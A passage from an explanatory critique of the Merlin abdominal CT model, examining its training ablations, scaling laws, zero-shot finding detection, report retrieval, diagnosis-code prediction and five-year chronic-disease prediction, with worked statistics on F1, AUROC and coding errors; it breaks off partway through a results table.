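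Training on reports alone, without diagnosis codes, lowered F1 from 0.741 to 0.730. If the spread that Patsatzi and colleagues found applies here, two identical training runs would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The model trained without codes was slightly better at matching scans to report impressions. After further training, it predicted five-year disease equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.757 for the model trained on both. A model trained only on codes reached 0.73 on that task.

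Blankemeier and colleagues conclude that using both codes and reports is better than using either alone. But they also say that reports account for most of the gains, and that adding codes may not be worth the effort where they are hard to get. The second conclusion has better support. A hospital without codes would mainly lose the ability to predict phenotypes without further training. Reports seem to help with that task too, since the same encoder had an AUROC of 0.801 when trained on codes alone, compared with 0.812 for Merlin.

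Splitting the reports had the largest effect on F1, raising it from 0.656 to 0.741 in joint training. (The paper's text gives the difference as 7.9 points, but its table gives 8.5.) The team expected this because the prompts are short. Gao and colleagues also saw an improvement from using single sentences.

Matching uses whole sections of a report, and splitting the reports made it slightly worse in joint training, from 0.726 to 0.696. Blankemeier and colleagues take this as a sign that training text should resemble the text the model will be used on. That is plausible, but splitting slightly improved matching in staged training, from 0.547 to 0.561, so it may not always make matching worse.

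### Choosing the encoder

The team compared encoder designs by training them on diagnosis codes alone, because that task is simple and averages over hundreds of phenotypes. Besides ResNets, they tested ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design with larger filters, and Swin, a type of transformer. The middle column shows how many slices the first filter spans and how many it moves at each step.

| Encoder | First filter: slices spanned / step | AUROC |
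|---|---|---|
| Swin | 4 / 4 | 0.736 |
| ConvNeXt-T (tiny) | 7 / 2 | 0.768 |
| ConvNeXt-S (small) | 7 / 2 | 0.761 |
| ConvNeXt-B (base) | 7 / 2 | 0.773 |
| ConvNeXt-B, filters three slices deep | 3 / 2 | 0.789 |
| ResNet50 | 3 / 1 | 0.798 |
| ResNet152 | 7 / 2 | 0.798 |
| ResNet152 | 3 / 2 | 0.798 |
| ResNet152 | 3 / 1 | 0.801 |

Filters that span fewer slices did better. The clearest case is ConvNeXt-B, which gained 0.016 when the team reduced the depth of its filters from seven slices to three. At 3 mm per slice, seven slices cover 2.1 cm of the body, and anatomy can change a lot over that distance. Moving the filter one slice at a time also preserves more detail from head to foot.

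Larger models did not always score higher in the table, although Blankemeier and colleagues say that performance consistently improved with model size. ConvNeXt-S scored lower than the smaller ConvNeXt-T, and ResNet152 beat ResNet50 by just 0.003 when both used the same first filter. A hospital short of computing power would probably lose little by using the smaller ResNet, at least for predicting codes.

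A ResNet was the best of the models compared on one A6000, but the result for Swin is weak evidence about transformers in general. Swin's memory demands limited the team to a version with 3 million parameters, the fewest of any model in the comparison. Its starting weights also differed, because they came from training to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

### Why altering the images hurt

Developers often train a model on slightly altered copies of its images so that it learns to ignore irrelevant differences, a technique called augmentation. The team tried a mild and a strong version, each starting from the weights learned from photographs and running for 100 epochs. The mild version sometimes resized the scan by up to 20%, added noise or changed the contrast. The strong version could resize scans by up to 40% and add more noise, and it also rotated some by up to 15 degrees and flipped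 half of them horizontally. Both made the model worse at recognizing findings from text, and the strong version had the larger effect.

Blankemeier and colleagues suspect that the altered scans no longer matched their reports. That seems right for some of the changes. After a horizontal flip, the liver appears on the left, but the report may still describe a cyst in the "right hepatic lobe". If a zoom shrinks an enlarged spleen to normal size, a report of "splenomegaly" becomes false.

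The noise may also have been too strong. In the strong version, its standard deviation went up to 0.3, which is 600 Hounsfield units if the team added the noise after rescaling intensities to run from 0 to 1. That would be enough to hide the difference between fat and liver. The experiment therefore rules out these two recipes, but gentler changes, such as shifting the scan by a few voxels, might still help.

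### How much more data would help

The team also trained Merlin on 1%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the training set (about 150 to 15,331 scans) and fitted a power law relating each score to the number of scans paired with reports.

| Score | Fitted law | Law's value at 15,331 scans | Measured value | Effect of doubling D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for findings | 0.458 × D^0.0524 | 0.759 | 0.741 | +3.7% |
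| AUROC for phenotypes | 0.479 × D^0.0568 | 0.828 | 0.812 | +4.0% |
| AUPRC for phenotypes | 0.0157 × D^0.239 | 0.157 | 0.142 | +18% |

Doubling the data multiplies F1 by 2^0.0524, or 1.037. Starting from the measured scores, about 30,700 scans should give an F1 of 0.768, an AUROC of 0.845 and an AUPRC of 0.168. An F1 of 0.80 would take about 66,000 scans, and 0.90 would take more than 600,000.

Even these estimates may be optimistic. All three laws give higher values at 15,331 scans than the team measured, which suggests the scores were already starting to level off.

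The AUROC law must fail eventually because AUROC can't exceed 1. Setting 0.479 × D^0.0568 equal to 1 gives D = (1/0.479)^(1/0.0568), or about 425,000 scans. Starting from the measured 0.812 instead raises the limit to about 600,000. In practice the law should fail well before that point, since some diagnosis codes describe conditions that a scan doesn't show, and more data can't make those predictions perfect.

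Datasets of that size already exist. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes a radiology model trained on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes, for which Merlin's law would give an impossible AUROC of about 1.1. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), which fits power laws of the same form to other radiology models, notes that recent studies caution against relying too heavily on such laws for prediction. Merlin's laws are most useful for planning modest increases in data, such as a doubling. Blankemeier and colleagues say a much larger dataset might need a different architecture, since they chose the current one for the amount of data they had.

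The laws also assume that any additional scans are like the ones Merlin already has. Patsatzi and colleagues tested the effect of different scans by combining the Merlin training set with 20,000 scans from a second institution, which they call Tri-Valley, to make a pool of 35,000. A model trained on 15,000 scans drawn at random from this pool had an F1 of 0.673 on Stanford's test set, compared with 0.741 for a model trained on 15,000 Stanford scans. So a hospital that adds another institution's data indiscriminately may get a model that performs worse on its own patients.

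Patsatzi and colleagues matched Merlin's F1 score with less than a third of its training data by selecting scans similar to those in Merlin's validation set. They ranked every scan in the pool by how closely its images resembled the nearest of the roughly 5,000 validation scans. They ranked the reports in the same way, then combined the two rankings by scoring each scan as 1/(60 + image rank) + 1/(60 + report rank). A model trained on the 4,500 highest-scoring scans reached an F1 of 0.742, compared with 0.648 for one trained on a random 4,500 from the same pool.

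The method saves more computing time than data, because someone still has to collect the 35,000 scans to choose from. It also favors scans that resemble Stanford's, which helps on Stanford's test set. When Patsatzi and colleagues cut the reference set to 200 scans, F1 fell to about 0.70, still well above the score for random selection.

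## Finding abnormalities and matching scans to reports from text alone

The Stanford team tested Merlin on checking a scan for a finding described in words and on matching a scan to its report. Neither task needs labels or further training.

### From phrases to a yes or no

In zero-shot classification, the user writes one list of phrases that describe a finding, covering its types, locations and severities, and another of phrases that rule it out. The computer averages the cosine similarities between the scan and the phrases in each list, and chooses the list with the higher average.

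Suppose a patient has a little ascites. The similarities in the table are invented, and only the first phrase in each list comes from the Merlin paper.

| "Present" phrases | Similarity | "Absent" phrases | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| large volume ascites present | 0.22 | no ascites | 0.25 |
| small volume ascites | 0.34 | no free fluid in the abdomen | 0.27 |
| fluid around the liver | 0.31 | no fluid around the liver | 0.23 |
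| Average | 0.29 | Average | 0.25 |

The "present" list scores 0.04 higher, so Merlin correctly flags the scan. With only the first phrase in each list, "absent" would have scored higher, 0.25 to 0.22, because the scan doesn't look like one with a large volume of fluid. A varied list makes such mistakes less likely.

Averaging the similarities gives the same result as comparing the scan with an average phrase. Let v be the scan's embedding, and let p and a be the average embeddings of the "present" and "absent" phrases, with every embedding scaled to length 1 before averaging. Merlin flags the finding when v · p is greater than v · a, or in other words when

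v · (p − a) > 0

This is a linear classifier. It multiplies each of the scan's 512 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The weights, p − a, come from text instead of labeled scans, and the cut-off is always zero, however common the finding is.

Prompt wording affects both how well the classifier separates scans with a finding from those without it and how readily it flags the finding. In a test on chest scans in *NV-Reason-CT*, changing the "absent" prompt from "No [finding]" to "[finding] is not present" lowered Merlin's average F1 from 0.358 to 0.308 and its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.59.

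Users have to write their own phrases for findings, because the software package from Blankemeier and colleagues supplies only the embeddings for that task. The package has ready-made settings for phenotypes, five-year prediction and reports.

### The 30 findings and their labels

The 30 abdominal findings vary in size and in how hard they are for a person to spot. The team wrote the two lists of phrases for each finding, searched the test reports for those phrases to identify positive and negative scans, and checked the labels by hand. It then balanced the scans so that half of those for each finding are positive.

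A scan counts as positive or negative for a finding only if its report mentions that finding. If a radiologist wrote nothing about the appendix, the scan is in neither group for appendicitis. The negative scans may therefore be unusual, since radiologists often note that a condition is absent because another doctor suspected it.

Blankemeier and colleagues used the same phrases to search the reports and to prompt the model. These phrases occur in Stanford's test reports, and the training reports probably contain many of them too, since they come from the same hospital and years. The paper's description of the prompts as "likely distinct" from the training text therefore seems doubtful. The test is still fair in the sense that the scans are new, but prompts worded differently may give worse results.

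### What F1 means when half the scans are positive

Let r be the share of positive scans that a model flags (its recall) and f the share of negative scans that it wrongly flags. With equal numbers of each,

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

A program that ignores the scan flags positives and negatives at the same rate, so r equals f. If it always answers "present", r and f are both 1 and F1 is 0.667. If it tosses a coin, F1 is 0.5. If it flags a random 19% of scans, F1 is about 0.28, and if it never flags anything, F1 is 0. All four programs are equally useless, but their scores range from 0 to 0.667 because F1 rises as they flag more scans.

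The table shows the scores on Stanford's test set. OpenCLIP is a model trained on images and captions from the web, and BioMedCLIP is a similar model trained on figures from biomedical papers. ResNetCLIP is the team's 2D counterpart to Merlin. All three take single slices as input.

| Model | Average F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, off the shelf | 0.276 | 0.262–0.288 |
| BioMedCLIP, off the shelf | 0.285 | 0.274–0.295 |
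| OpenCLIP, fine-tuned on single slices | 0.272 | 0.260–0.283 |
| ResNetCLIP, fine-tuned on single slices | 0.293 | 0.279–0.305 |
| BioMedCLIP, fine-tuned on single slices | 0.432 | 0.419–0.443 |
| BioMedCLIP, combining slices | 0.587 | 0.568–0.604 |
| ResNetCLIP, combining slices | 0.614 | 0.595–0.623 |
| OpenCLIP, combining slices | 0.632 | 0.613–0.647 |
| Always "present" | 0.667 | – |
| Merlin | 0.741 | 0.727–0.755 |

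Every rival model had a lower F1 score than a program that always answers "present". Merlin's F1 is 2.6 times that of off-the-shelf BioMedCLIP, but this ratio is a poor measure of how much better Merlin reads scans. A model could score about 0.27 by always answering "present" for 12 of the findings and "absent" for the other 18. The weak models may have answered "absent" too often. AUROC would show whether they could distinguish scans with a finding from scans without it, but the paper's tables for this test give only F1.

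The off-the-shelf models' scores also depend on how the team combined the slices. The team compared each slice with the prompts and averaged the similarities, so a gallstone visible in five of 160 slices hardly changed the result. When the team used only the most similar slice for each prompt, F1 rose by 32% for BioMedCLIP, to roughly 0.38, and by 29% for OpenCLIP, to roughly 0.36.

In the 2024 preprint, Blankemeier and colleagues compared Merlin with only these two models on this test. In the published version, they added the fine-tuned models, which were trained on the same scans, reports and codes as Merlin. This makes the comparison much fairer and reduces Merlin's lead over the best rival from 0.456 to 0.109. The paper's main figure for this test omits the slice-combining models, whose scores are in the supplement.

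Even the fine-tuned models had handicaps. The single-slice models trained on one random slice from each scan, paired with text about the whole abdomen or one region of it. A slice through the bladder doesn't include the spleen, so the text often described things the slice didn't show. The slice-combining models used all 160 slices, but they trained in that form for only 10 epochs, with batches of 2, 8 or 16 scans, while Merlin trained for 100 epochs with batches of 18. Blankemeier and colleagues attribute Merlin's lead to processing the whole volume in 3D. 3D processing probably helps, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the differences in training.

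### How good is 0.741?

For a single finding, the formula above means that a model with an F1 of 0.741 gets between 65% and 79% of its answers right. At the low end, it catches every positive scan but wrongly flags 70% of the negative ones. At the high end, it gives no false alarms but catches only 59% of the positives. Merlin is therefore clearly better than guessing, but it makes many mistakes.

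F1 would be much lower for a rare finding in everyday use than on a balanced test. Suppose a model catches 74% of positive scans and wrongly flags 26% of negative ones, which gives an F1 of 0.74 on a balanced test. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the finding, it would flag 37 of those 50 and 247 patients who don't have it. Only 13% of the flagged patients would have the finding, and F1 would fall to 0.22, even though the model's error rates on positive and negative scans are unchanged.

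Dahal, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) ran Merlin on the full, unbalanced public test set in *Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification*. They had to recreate the prompts with a large language model because the released weights came without the originals. Merlin's average F1 was 0.47 and its AUROC was 0.72.

The different mix of scans probably explains only part of the drop from 0.741. Dahal and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the mix because it averages the share of positive scans a model gets right and the share of negative scans it gets right. Merlin's was 0.64, towards the low end of what you'd expect from an F1 of 0.741, so the new prompts may have worked less well than the originals.

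### Easy and hard findings

Merlin does best on findings that are large or obvious. Blankemeier and colleagues report that at the first outside hospital, its scores stayed high for fluid around the lungs, fluid in the abdomen (ascites), an enlarged spleen or prostate, a surgically removed gallbladder, swelling throughout the soft tissues (anasarca), and a bulge in the main abdominal artery (an aortic aneurysm). Scores were lower for appendicitis, cancer that has spread, enlarged lymph nodes, and air that has escaped from the bowel into the abdominal cavity (free air).

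The findings that are hard to detect tend to be small or depend on exact location. A normal appendix is about 6 mm wide, or four voxels at Merlin's resolution, and the signs of inflammation around it can be faint. Air stands out on CT, but the bowel normally contains some, so the model has to tell whether a small pocket lies inside the bowel wall or outside it.

Appendicitis and free air are also among the most urgent findings on the list. A hospital that wants to move emergency scans up the queue would need to check the scores for those two findings, because the average over 30 findings doesn't show how the model does on each one.

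A later paper, *TotalFM* (2026), introduces another CT model and reports a similar pattern on 17 of the 30 findings, chosen because software can outline the organs involved. Merlin tended to do better than the newer model on findings in the aorta and lungs, and about equally well on the rest.

### Spine fractures

The team tested the 31st finding, spinal fracture, on VerSe, a public collection of spine CT scans with expert fracture grades for each vertebra. Merlin's F1 was 0.767, slightly above its average for the abdominal findings. The 95% interval runs from 0.623 to 0.867 (one of the paper's tables gives 0.630 as the lower end), so Merlin's true performance could be anywhere from poor to good. The interval includes 0.667, the score that always answering "present" would get if half the scans had fractures.

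The test was also easier than real use because the team used the experts' annotations to choose which part of a scan with a fracture to give the model. For scans without fractures, the team used the center. A hospital wouldn't know in advance where a fracture was, so it couldn't crop the scan this way.

### Did prompts really beat training on labels?

The team also trained a linear probe to detect the same 30 findings from the output of Merlin's unchanged image encoder. The team labeled each finding in each report as positive, negative or missing, and left the missing ones out of the loss. The probe's average F1 was 0.641 (interval 0.574 to 0.701) with the full training set and 0.577 with a tenth of the data. Zero-shot Merlin, which used none of these labels, scored 0.741.

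Blankemeier and colleagues suggest that Merlin's zero-shot performance benefits from the link between images and language that it learned in training. They point to similar results for CLIP, which popularized this kind of training with photographs and captions.

The zero-shot rule is a linear classifier, like the probe. One layer turns the encoder's 2,048 numbers into the 512-number embedding, so the weights p − a correspond to one set of weights on the 2,048 numbers. The probe could in principle have learned that same set. If the probe did worse, either its training failed to find good weights or it was evaluated on a harder test.

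The team trained the probe from random weights for only 10 epochs, at the same low starting learning rate they used for the whole network. A single new layer usually needs a higher rate, so the probe may have been undertrained. Some findings may also have had too few positive scans to learn from.

The tests also seem to differ. The team balanced the zero-shot test but doesn't mention balancing the supervised one. If the supervised test kept the natural mix of scans, that alone would lower its F1, as in the example of 1,000 patients above. The probe's interval is also about 4.5 times as wide as zero-shot Merlin's, which would be surprising if both scores came from the same scans.

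Dahal and colleagues found that models trained on labels did better than zero-shot Merlin on the same scans. Their five supervised models had F1 scores from 0.54 to 0.63, compared with 0.47 for zero-shot Merlin, and AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.83, compared with 0.72. These models had some advantages over a linear probe, because Dahal and colleagues trained the whole networks and chose the cut-offs that gave the best F1 on the validation set. But labels also helped with Merlin's own encoder on chest scans. *NV-Reason-CT* lists an F1 of 0.496 for a classifier trained on the encoder's output, compared with 0.358 from prompts on nearly the same scans.

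The claim that zero-shot Merlin beats supervised training is weak. A group that already has labels for a finding should probably train a classifier on them. Zero-shot prompts are most useful for findings that nobody has labeled.

### Matching a scan to its report

To test matching, called retrieval, the team divided the test set into separate pools of scans and their reports. Within each pool, the computer ranks the reports by how similar their embeddings are to a given scan's. The main score is how often the scan's own report ranks first, averaged over all pools.

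| Pool size | Random guess | Right findings first | Right findings in top 8 | Right impressions first | Right impressions in top 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.1% | 78.0% | 98.9% | 35.2% | 79.6% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 69.6% | 96.8% | 25.3% | 66.3% |
| 128 | 0.8% | 60.8% | 92.7% | 17.4% | 53.2% |

Unlike F1 on the balanced test, these scores have a clear baseline, which is random guessing. Off-the-shelf OpenCLIP and BioMedCLIP do little better than guessing, at 1.6% and 2.1% for findings in pools of 64. Merlin scores similarly when searching from text to scan, at 68.7% for findings and 27.7% for impressions.

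In pools of 1,024, Merlin still ranks the right findings section first more than 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The test set is only large enough for five full pools of that size, so this figure is less certain than the others. The slice-combining models did only slightly better than guessing.

A model could score high on matching scans to findings without recognizing disease, because findings sections are long and contain many incidental clues. Some give the number of the image that shows a lesion, and a reference to image 322 can't belong to a scan with 200 images. Radiologists also word their reports differently. If one mostly reads scans from a particular machine, a model could match that radiologist's style to the look of the machine's images.

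The impressions test helps rule out some of these shortcuts. Merlin was trained only on findings sections, and impressions are shorter, with different wording and less incidental detail. If Merlin's matching depended entirely on quirks of the findings sections, its score on impressions would fall to chance, about 1.6% in pools of 64. It scored 25.3%, so much of what it learned must relate to content that the two sections share.

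That content can still include shortcuts, such as the patient's sex or a past operation. But the gap between 69.6% and 25.3% doesn't measure how much Merlin relies on shortcuts, because impressions also contain less information. If ten patients in a pool have impressions that amount to "no acute abnormality", even an expert could not tell which impression belongs to which scan.

Other developers have adopted the test. *Scaling Self-Supervised and Cross-Modal Pretraining for Volumetric CT Transformers* (2025) uses both sections to search for scans and adds a version that combines them. Hospitals, though, already have each scan's own report on file. Blankemeier and colleagues propose using retrieval to find earlier patients with similar scans. For that purpose, a report from a different patient with the same disease would be a success, but the matching test counts it as an error.

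## Predicting diagnosis codes from a scan

For this task, Merlin takes only the scan as input and outputs 1,692 probabilities, one for each phenotype (group of diagnosis codes) in its training data. For each of the 5,137 scans in the test set, the Stanford team compared these probabilities with the codes the hospital recorded for the same visit.

### Which phenotypes count

The team scored only the 692 phenotypes with more than 20 positive scans in the test set, because AUROC is unreliable with few positives. If a phenotype has two positive scans, each determines half of the score, so one unusual scan can lower it from 1 to 0.5. Even with 21 positives, an AUROC of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.11, according to a standard formula. The average over all the phenotypes is much more reliable.

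This rule leaves out exactly 1,000 phenotypes. Merlin still outputs a probability for each, but Blankemeier and colleagues don't report how good those predictions are, so a hospital would have to test them before using them.

The average weights every phenotype equally, however common it is. Abdominal pain, the most common group of phenotypes, applies to 68% of the test scans, and the next most common, noninfective gastrointestinal disorders, applies to 51%. Some of the rarest phenotypes apply to about 0.4%.

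### What the 81% means

Merlin's average AUROC is 0.812, with a 95% interval from 0.808 to 0.816. According to the paper's main text, 258 phenotypes score above 0.85 and 102 score above 0.9. The supplementary table lists 259 and 93. Blankemeier and colleagues don't explain the difference. By either count, about one phenotype in seven scores above 0.9.

NIH described this as Merlin's performance rising to 90% "for a subset of 102 codes". These are the phenotypes that scored above 0.9 on the test set, and nobody chose them beforehand. Some of the rarer ones probably passed 0.9 by chance and would score lower on new patients.

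The 81% is how often Merlin scores a scan with a given code above one without it, though people often misread it as accuracy. A hospital has one scan at a time rather than a pair to compare, so it has to choose a cut-off score above which it counts the code as present.

### Why most alarms would be false

Merlin's average AUPRC of 0.142 is 4.6 times the 0.031 that guessing would score, but still far from a perfect 1.

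Blankemeier and colleagues also averaged AUROC and AUPRC separately for the most common and the rarest quarter of the phenotypes, with 173 in each. The AUROCs are almost identical, but the AUPRC is nearly six times as high for the common ones. The lower half of the table gives a hypothetical example with 10,000 scans and one phenotype of typical prevalence from each quarter. It assumes that Merlin's scores for positive and negative scans follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, an AUROC of about 0.81 allows a cut-off that catches 73% of positive scans and wrongly flags 27% of negative ones.

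| | Most common quarter | Rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average prevalence | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| AUROC | 0.804 | 0.808 |
| AUPRC | 0.290 | 0.050 |
| AUPRC divided by prevalence | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Positive scans in 10,000 | 870 | 60 |
| Positive scans caught | 635 | 44 |
| False alarms | 2,465 | 2,684 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 20% | 1.6% |

For the rare phenotype, there are about 61 false alarms for every correct one, because negative scans far outnumber positive ones. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more positives. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of negative scans, there are 99 false alarms, and Merlin catches only 8 of the 60 positives.

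### What the team compared Merlin with

NIH says that Merlin outperformed "several variants of two other models" on this task. These were encoders that the team itself trained on the same codes when choosing Merlin's design. The best of them, Merlin's own encoder trained only on the codes, had an AUROC of 0.801.

Adding reports raised the AUROC by just 0.011. The number of phenotypes with an AUROC above 0.85 rose from 235 to 259. The AUPRC hardly changed, from 0.140 to 0.142, and for the rarest quarter of phenotypes it fell from 0.054 to 0.050. Training on whole reports, without splitting them by organ, gave a higher AUPRC of 0.153, so a group that only wants to predict codes could skip the splitting.

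The team also tested other developers' encoders on the same codes by leaving each encoder unchanged and training a single new layer on its output. Merlin's AUROC was 7.7% higher than that of Google's CT Foundation, and Microsoft's MedImageInsight had an AUROC 16.6% lower than Merlin's. But the comparison favored Merlin because its encoder had already trained for 100 epochs to predict these codes from the same training scans. When the team repeated the comparison with Google's model using small multi-layer networks instead of a single layer, Merlin's lead shrank to 3.0%. With a tenth of the labels, the lead grew to 14.7%, but Merlin's encoder had already trained on all the labels.

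The single-layer results are also doubtful because the layers may have been undertrained, like the probe for findings. The 3D models that the team had trained on images alone, or from scratch, scored 35.8% lower than Merlin. If Merlin scored about 0.81, these models scored about 0.52, barely better than guessing. When the team trained the whole networks instead, the gap fell to 5.3%, which would put these models at about 0.77.

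### Altering a scan until the prediction falls

Merlin could use shortcuts to predict codes, as it could when matching scans to reports. For example, it might learn that patients with a drainage tube often have a code for fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), and then predict the code from the tube rather than the fluid.

To check for this, Blankemeier and colleagues used Latent Shift, a method that one of them, Joseph Paul Cohen, had developed with others for chest X-rays. It produces a counterfactual, which shows how a scan would have to change for Merlin to become less confident.

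The method needs a second network that compresses a scan into a short list of numbers, z, and then rebuilds the scan from the list. Let D(z) be the rebuilt scan and f the probability that Merlin gives for a phenotype. The computer works out how f would respond to a small change in each number in z, then moves all of them in the direction that lowers f:

z′ = z − λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z

Here λ sets the size of the change. The network then builds a new scan, D(z′), which a person compares with the original. Rebuilding the scan from z′ keeps the result close to a realistic CT. Changing the voxels directly would be simpler, but it could alter the model's prediction through tiny, scattered changes that a person wouldn't recognize as anything.

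The team published two examples of altered scans. The first scan, from a public archive, shows fluid around the left lung, and the altered version has less fluid. The second, from Stanford's test set, shows an enlarged spleen, which is smaller in the altered version. In both cases Merlin's prediction seems to depend on the feature a radiologist would look for.

That is reassuring, but only for these two scans. The team chose pleural effusion and enlarged spleen because their signs are well understood and easy to see in a single slice, so a model has the least need for a shortcut to detect them. A phenotype like high blood pressure, which may have no direct sign in the abdomen, would be a harder test. The method can also miss shortcuts that the second network doesn't reproduce. For example, if a thin tube disappears when the network compresses and rebuilds the scan, the comparison can't show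 whether Merlin was using the tube.

A stronger test would apply the method to a random sample of positive scans across many phenotypes. Radiologists who didn't know the phenotype could mark what had changed, and the team could count how often the change was in the expected place.

### How far sex and age could go

A patient's sex is a much simpler shortcut than a drainage tube. An abdominal CT shows whether a patient has a prostate or a uterus, and 57% of the test scans are of women. Suppose a model can recognize only a patient's sex, and the phenotype is a rare prostate condition. The model ranks every positive scan above every woman's scan and orders the men's scans at random. Its AUROC is then 0.57 + 0.43/2, or 0.78, even though it can't detect disease. For a rare ovarian condition, the same model would get 0.72.

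These figures would have fallen to 0.5 if the team had compared men only with men and women only with women, but the paper doesn't mention such a comparison. Age could have a similar effect on many more phenotypes. Thinning bones and calcium in the arteries show roughly how old a patient is, and older patients have more codes for chronic diseases.

Blankemeier and colleagues don't report how well age and sex alone predict the same 692 phenotypes, so it's unclear how much of Merlin's 0.812 score comes from signs of the diseases themselves. Outside researchers can now test this because the expanded dataset includes age and sex.

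### How reliable the codes are

Errors in diagnosis codes would limit even a model that used all the right signs. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, a systematic review of 280 studies, compared diagnosis codes with a reference standard, most often the patient's chart. In the middle half of results, 44.0% to 91.4% of patients with a condition had the code for it, and 59.4% to 91.1% of patients with a code had the condition. Codes were better for ruling conditions out, as 90.0% to 99.5% of patients without a code didn't have the condition.

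Codes for abdominal illness can be especially incomplete. *Comparison and bias analysis of medically attended acute gastroenteritis incidence estimates* compared survey answers with medical records. Of 80 people who said they had contacted their health provider about acute gastroenteritis, only 29 had a code for it. Most of the others had contact with the provider in that period, but it was recorded under different codes, including codes for symptoms. Misremembering may explain some of the disagreement. Still, training data built from such records would label many patients with gastroenteritis as not having it.

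The accuracy of diagnosis codes also depends on where the patient was treated and which codes researchers count. In *Validity of diagnostic codes used to ascertain maternal injuries during pregnancy*, reviewers confirmed 71% of the injuries indicated by any injury code from any kind of visit. They confirmed 100% when the researchers used a narrower list of codes and only inpatient or emergency visits. This is mildly encouraging for Merlin because most of the patients in its dataset were inpatients or emergency patients, but its phenotypes cover far more than injuries.

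Some researchers count a patient as having a chronic condition only if the patient has at least two codes for it. *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* checked this rule against charts at UCLA for 23 conditions. Merlin's labels require only one code from one visit.

If coding errors are unrelated to anything visible in the scan, they make a model look worse than it is. Let A be the AUROC the model would get with correct labels, p the share of coded patients who have the condition, and q the share of uncoded patients who have it. Then

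Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p − q)

If p is 0.75, about the middle of the range in the review, and q is 0.02, a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.79, and a perfect model would score 0.865. Merlin's true AUROC for some diseases may therefore be higher than its measured score.

The formula also implies that, under the same assumption, no model can score above 0.9 unless p − q is more than 0.8. So for the 93 or 102 phenotypes on which Merlin scored above 0.9, either the codes are fairly accurate or Merlin has partly learned to predict the coding itself. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the codes with patients' charts.

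### Suggesting codes for billing

Blankemeier and colleagues propose that Merlin could identify the right ICD codes from a scan, which might reduce billing errors and denied insurance claims. Merlin seems well suited to this task, because billing requires predicting codes, and it matters less whether the disease is visible on the scan.

Merlin predicts phenotypes, but billing requires a specific diagnosis code. The 16,553 codes in the data map to 1,692 phenotypes, or about ten codes for each, so someone would still have to choose among them.

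Merlin would also make too many wrong suggestions. The 692 phenotypes have an average prevalence of 3.1%, so about 21 of them apply to a typical visit. At the cut-off used in the table above, Merlin would suggest about 16 of those 21, along with about 180 that don't apply. With a cut-off that wrongly flags only 1% of negatives, it would suggest about 3 correct phenotypes and 7 wrong ones. Based on these rough estimates, checking the list could take a coder longer than reading the chart.

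The bigger problem is that Merlin learned from past diagnosis codes, including the mistakes. Suppose two groups of 100 patients have equally visible gallstones, but the hospital recorded the code for 80 patients in the first group and only 40 in the second. If the model can tell from a scan which group a patient is in, it gets the lowest training loss by predicting 80% for the first group and 40% for the second. It would then suggest the code less often for the second group, even though more codes are missing there (60, compared with 20 in the first).

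A test against the hospital's own codes would give the model a higher score for this. To find out whether Merlin reduces billing errors, a hospital would need to have experts recode a sample of visits from the full charts, then check whether Merlin's suggestions bring the original codes closer to the experts' codes.

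## Predicting chronic disease up to five years ahead

The phenotype scores apply to the hospital visit that included the scan. The Stanford team also trained Merlin to estimate whether a patient would be newly diagnosed with a chronic disease in the five years after the scan. This work is the basis for the claim that Merlin can predict disease years before it begins.

### Six diseases and four classes of patient

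The six diseases are chronic kidney disease, diabetes, hypertension (high blood pressure), osteoporosis (fragile bones), ischemic heart disease (narrowed arteries that reduce blood flow to the heart muscle), and atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, a wider group that also includes strokes from clogged arteries. Blankemeier and colleagues chose them because they are common and early treatment can help. About 120 million Americans have hypertension, and about 10 million have osteoporosis, the least common of the six. The approach builds on *Opportunistic Incidence Prediction of Multiple Chronic Diseases from Abdominal CT Imaging* (Blankemeier, Gallegos and colleagues, 2022), which also used one model to predict several diseases.

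For each disease, the team used the dates of patients' diagnosis codes to sort them into four classes.

| Class | What the records show | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | No code before the scan or in the next five years, and records that continue for at least five years | Negative example |
| Progressor | No code before the scan, and a first code within five years after it | Positive example |
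| Already diagnosed | A code before the scan | Left out |
| Censored | No code, but the records stop within five years | Left out |

Suppose a woman has a scan for abdominal pain in March 2015. Her records show a hypertension code from 2012, a first diabetes code in June 2018, a first osteoporosis code in September 2021, and a last visit in 2022. She counts as already diagnosed with hypertension and as a progressor for diabetes. She counts as healthy for osteoporosis, because that code came after the five-year window ended in March 2020, and healthy for the other three diseases.

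"Healthy" therefore only means that a patient has no code for one particular disease. This woman has high blood pressure and was unwell enough to need a scan, but she counts as a healthy example for four diseases.

If she had moved away in January 2019, she would still be a progressor for diabetes, because she got that code before she left. She would be censored for the four diseases where she had counted as healthy. Patients who leave early can therefore stay in the data only as positive examples.

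The team gave Merlin six new outputs, one for each disease, and trained it further on scans left out of its original training and validation. If a patient was already diagnosed with a disease or censored for it, the team ignored that output for that patient. As before, the team used 60% of the scans for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

### Results for each disease

The team trained four other models on the same task, two of them from random weights. The third was Merlin's image network with weights learned from everyday photographs, and the fourth was that network after training on diagnosis codes but not reports. The table shows AUROCs with 95% intervals for models trained on all the labels.

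| Disease | Positive / negative training examples | Swin, random weights | ResNet152, random weights | ResNet152, photographs | ResNet152, photographs and codes | Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 90 / 513 | 0.55 (0.50–0.59) | 0.63 (0.58–0.67) | 0.74 (0.70–0.77) | 0.76 (0.73–0.80) | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) |
| Diabetes | 80 / 474 | 0.73 (0.68–0.77) | 0.74 (0.69–0.78) | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) | 0.72 (0.68–0.76) | 0.72 (0.68–0.76) |
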